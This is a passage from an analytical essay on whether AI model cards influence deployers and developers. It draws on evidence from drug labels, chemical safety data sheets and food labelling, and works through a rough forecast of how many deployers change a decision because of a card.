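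Two changes to the example would raise the risk at which the hospital buys the safeguard. If the safeguard prevents only half of the loss, it is worth buying only above a 10% risk, so a card that raises the estimate to 8% isn't enough to justify it. And if patients or insurers bear 700,000 of the loss, preventing the whole loss saves the hospital only 300,000. A hospital that considers only its own costs would then buy the safeguard only if the risk were above about 17%.

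Real organisations don't calculate this precisely, and they may add a safeguard because a regulator or a worried colleague asks for one. The model is most useful for ruling out effects. If a document gives readers no reason to revise their estimate, it shouldn't change their choice, however many of them read it.

### How deployers differ from shoppers, patients and prescribers

Deployers differ from the people in the label studies in ways that could make them more or less responsive to a document.

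| | Shoppers | Patients | Prescribers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Usually little | Usually little | High | Varies, and different people hold different parts |
| Stakes of one choice | Small | Their own health | One patient's health | Possibly thousands of people |
| How often they choose | Several times a week | With each new medicine | Many times a day | Perhaps a few times a year |
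| Ability to test the product | Mostly taste | Notice some side effects | Rarely see uncommon harms | Can often use their own data |
| Who decides | One person | Patient and doctor | Doctor, with a pharmacist as a check | Buyers, technical staff and managers |
| Legal risk of ignoring the document | None | None | Patients can sue | Depends on contracts and local law |
| Changes after purchase | None | None | New warnings | Updates to the model itself |

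**Expertise** should make deployers somewhat more responsive, mainly because they are more likely to understand what they read. There is good evidence, at least for Medication Guides, that skilled readers understand more, but much weaker evidence that they then act on it, since doctors barely changed how they prescribed cisapride. Many deployers aren't experts, and even technical staff in Amsterdam didn't know particular benchmarks.

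**Higher stakes** should also lead people to read more, but the evidence for this is weak. People sign mortgages without reading the papers, and Bubb quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who said of his own home loan, "I didn't read, I just signed".

**How often people choose** could make model documentation more or less effective than labels. An organisation that rarely buys AI has time to study each model but no habit of reading the documents, while a doctor has the habit but sees so many warnings that each may have less effect. No study separates these effects for deployers, so this difference gives little reason to change the forecast.

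A card influences deployers less on anything they can measure by testing the product themselves. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it for accuracy, so many would find a serious fault without reading a card. Cards should matter more for facts that deployers can't discover themselves, such as what the training data contained. The evidence that hospitals test is fairly good, but the surveys don't show whether a card changes what they test.

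Division of labour helps if someone has the job of reading the card and the power to act on it. Otherwise, each person may assume that somebody else has checked, as doctors and pharmacists may have done with cisapride. The evidence on AI committees is weak because it comes mainly from organisations describing their own practices.

**Liability** should make deployers more likely to follow specific instructions, though doctors often ignored warnings even though they could be sued. It also affects what developers write. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a company can use a formally correct disclosure to argue in court that it hid nothing. A developer who wanted that defense would list every conceivable risk, which would tell deployers little about the particular model. The net effect is uncertain, and there is little evidence.

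**Changes after purchase** make a card less reliable. A tablet stays the same after a patient buys it, but a developer can update a model every few months, and a deployer can alter its behaviour with new instructions or data. An update does give the deployer another chance to reconsider its safeguards. The overall effect is probably negative, but this conclusion rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

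These differences suggest that deployers will respond more than shoppers or patients do to a specific limitation they learn about before buying. There is little reason to expect them to respond much more than prescribers do to a general warning or a request for continued monitoring.

### What employers did with chemical safety sheets

Employers who buy hazardous chemicals resemble deployers in some ways more closely than any reader of a medicine label does. Under US rules introduced in 1983, chemical manufacturers must give these employers data sheets that describe hazards, precautions and emergency measures. Employers can then choose a safer chemical or protect their workers better, much as deployers can choose another model or add a safeguard.

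Fung and colleagues cite a 1992 GAO report in which 30% of the employers surveyed had switched to safer chemicals in response to information about chemical hazards. That is a large effect for a document, especially as many of the safety data sheets were poor. In one analysis, only about half were even partly accurate in every section. Workers understood only about 60% of the information, and those who understood it made limited use of it. Fung and colleagues conclude that the system works better between chemical producers and their business customers than as protection for individual workers.

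The 30% figure probably overstates the sheets' effect. Employers reported their own behaviour, and some might have switched anyway because of cost, publicity or fear of lawsuits. The rules also made employers train their workers, so the sheets weren't the only influence. Even so, the result is a reason to expect organisations to respond more than individuals do, especially when a safer substitute is available.

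### A rough forecast

The earlier example with 100 hospitals used invented numbers for the six steps between publishing a card and changing a decision. Findings from research on labels and documents can replace some of those numbers. This forecast assumes the card states a specific limitation that matters to the deployer.

| Step | Low | High | Where the rates come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card reaches the deployer | 94% | 100% | Borrowed: pharmacies that gave out a leaflet; popular models that had a card |
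| Someone opens it | 25% | 91% | Borrowed: British shoppers who looked at nutrition information; participants who read some of Boyd's datasheet |
| They find the fact | 75% | 82% | Borrowed: readers of medicine leaflets with the EU template and a redesigned one |
| They understand it | 65% | 90% | Borrowed: patients with adequate literacy reading Medication Guides; readers of EU leaflets |
| They believe it applies to them | 50% | 90% | Guess |
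| They change a use or add a safeguard | 25% | 75% | Guess |
| All six steps | 1% | 45% | Multiplication |

None of these rates was measured in deployers. The Hugging Face experiment doesn't provide such rates either, because it counted downloads and didn't track what people did with the models.

A range from 1% to 45% is too wide to be much use. Most of the uncertainty is about how often deployers open the card and how often they act on it. The high rate is 3.6 times the low one for opening and three times the low one for acting, but only about 1.5 times for finding and understanding combined. Researchers have studied finding and understanding most thoroughly, so another comprehension test would do little to narrow the forecast.

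Multiplying the rates for each step can also give the wrong answer, even if every rate is accurate, because the people who open a card are often the ones who would understand it and act. Suppose half of deployers are careful and pass each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average rate for each step is 50%, so multiplying the three rates gives 12.5%. But about 36% of deployers pass all three steps, and nearly all of them are careful ones.

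The low forecast also double-counts failures to find a fact, because its 65% rate for understanding is borrowed from a test in which patients had to find the answers as well as understand them. The steps also leave out cases where a deployer hears about a limitation from a colleague who read the card, or where a software supplier builds the limit into its product.

Studies that measured the whole chain at once avoid some of these problems. After the 1998 cisapride warning, the share of users with a contraindication fell by 2 percentage points, a 3% to 8% reduction in unsafe use, depending on the insurer. Among employers who received chemical safety information, 30% said they had switched. Deployers probably fall between the two. They often choose as organisations, like the employers, but the 30% figure was not measured against a comparison group.

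If a model card states a specific, relevant limitation and is available before purchase, a reasonable guess is that 10% to 15% of deployers would change a use or add a safeguard because of it. The figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. It should be higher if a committee has to read the card before approving a purchase, and close to zero if the card contains only boilerplate.

Many cards don't state such a limitation, which lowers the average. If one card in five did, 2% to 3% of all deployers who receive a card would change their decision because of it. That could still prevent a lot of harm if those deployers include large hospital groups or companies with millions of users.

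### Whether AI developers would change their models

Disclosure could lead developers to improve their models even if few deployers read the cards. Companies sometimes act before customers have had time to react. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic emissions nearly a year before the first figures became public. Food companies also began introducing healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory.

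A voluntary model card puts less pressure on the company that writes it than a mandatory label does. Chilean food makers couldn't leave a warning off a sugary cereal, and government inspectors, not restaurants, decided the hygiene grades. An AI developer usually chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so leaving out an embarrassing result is easier than fixing the model.

The available evidence on AI developers is suggestive at best. The makers of the toxicity model largely fixed its bias, but that doesn't show the model card was the reason. Business customers may already influence what developers disclose, but this changes the documents rather than the models.

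Developers might also improve the published number without improving the model. When factories had to report their toxic emissions, some made reductions only on paper, and others switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been more harmful. Leslie, one of the hygiene study's researchers, warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor. A sepsis predictor whose card reported only the share of cases it catches could score almost perfectly by raising an alert for nearly every patient, which would make its alerts useless to the hospital.

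Pressure on developers to improve is likely to be strongest when buyers can compare results on a standard test, outsiders can check those results, and the fault is cheap to fix. Error rates for different patient groups could meet all three conditions, unlike a vague duty to describe "limitations", which meets none. Large buyers could create some of this pressure without a law, much as regulators made mortgage reports matter by consulting them before approving bank mergers. If several hospital groups refused to buy a sepsis predictor without independently checked results for surgical patients, its developer would have a reason to run that test and fix any poor performance before selling to anyone.
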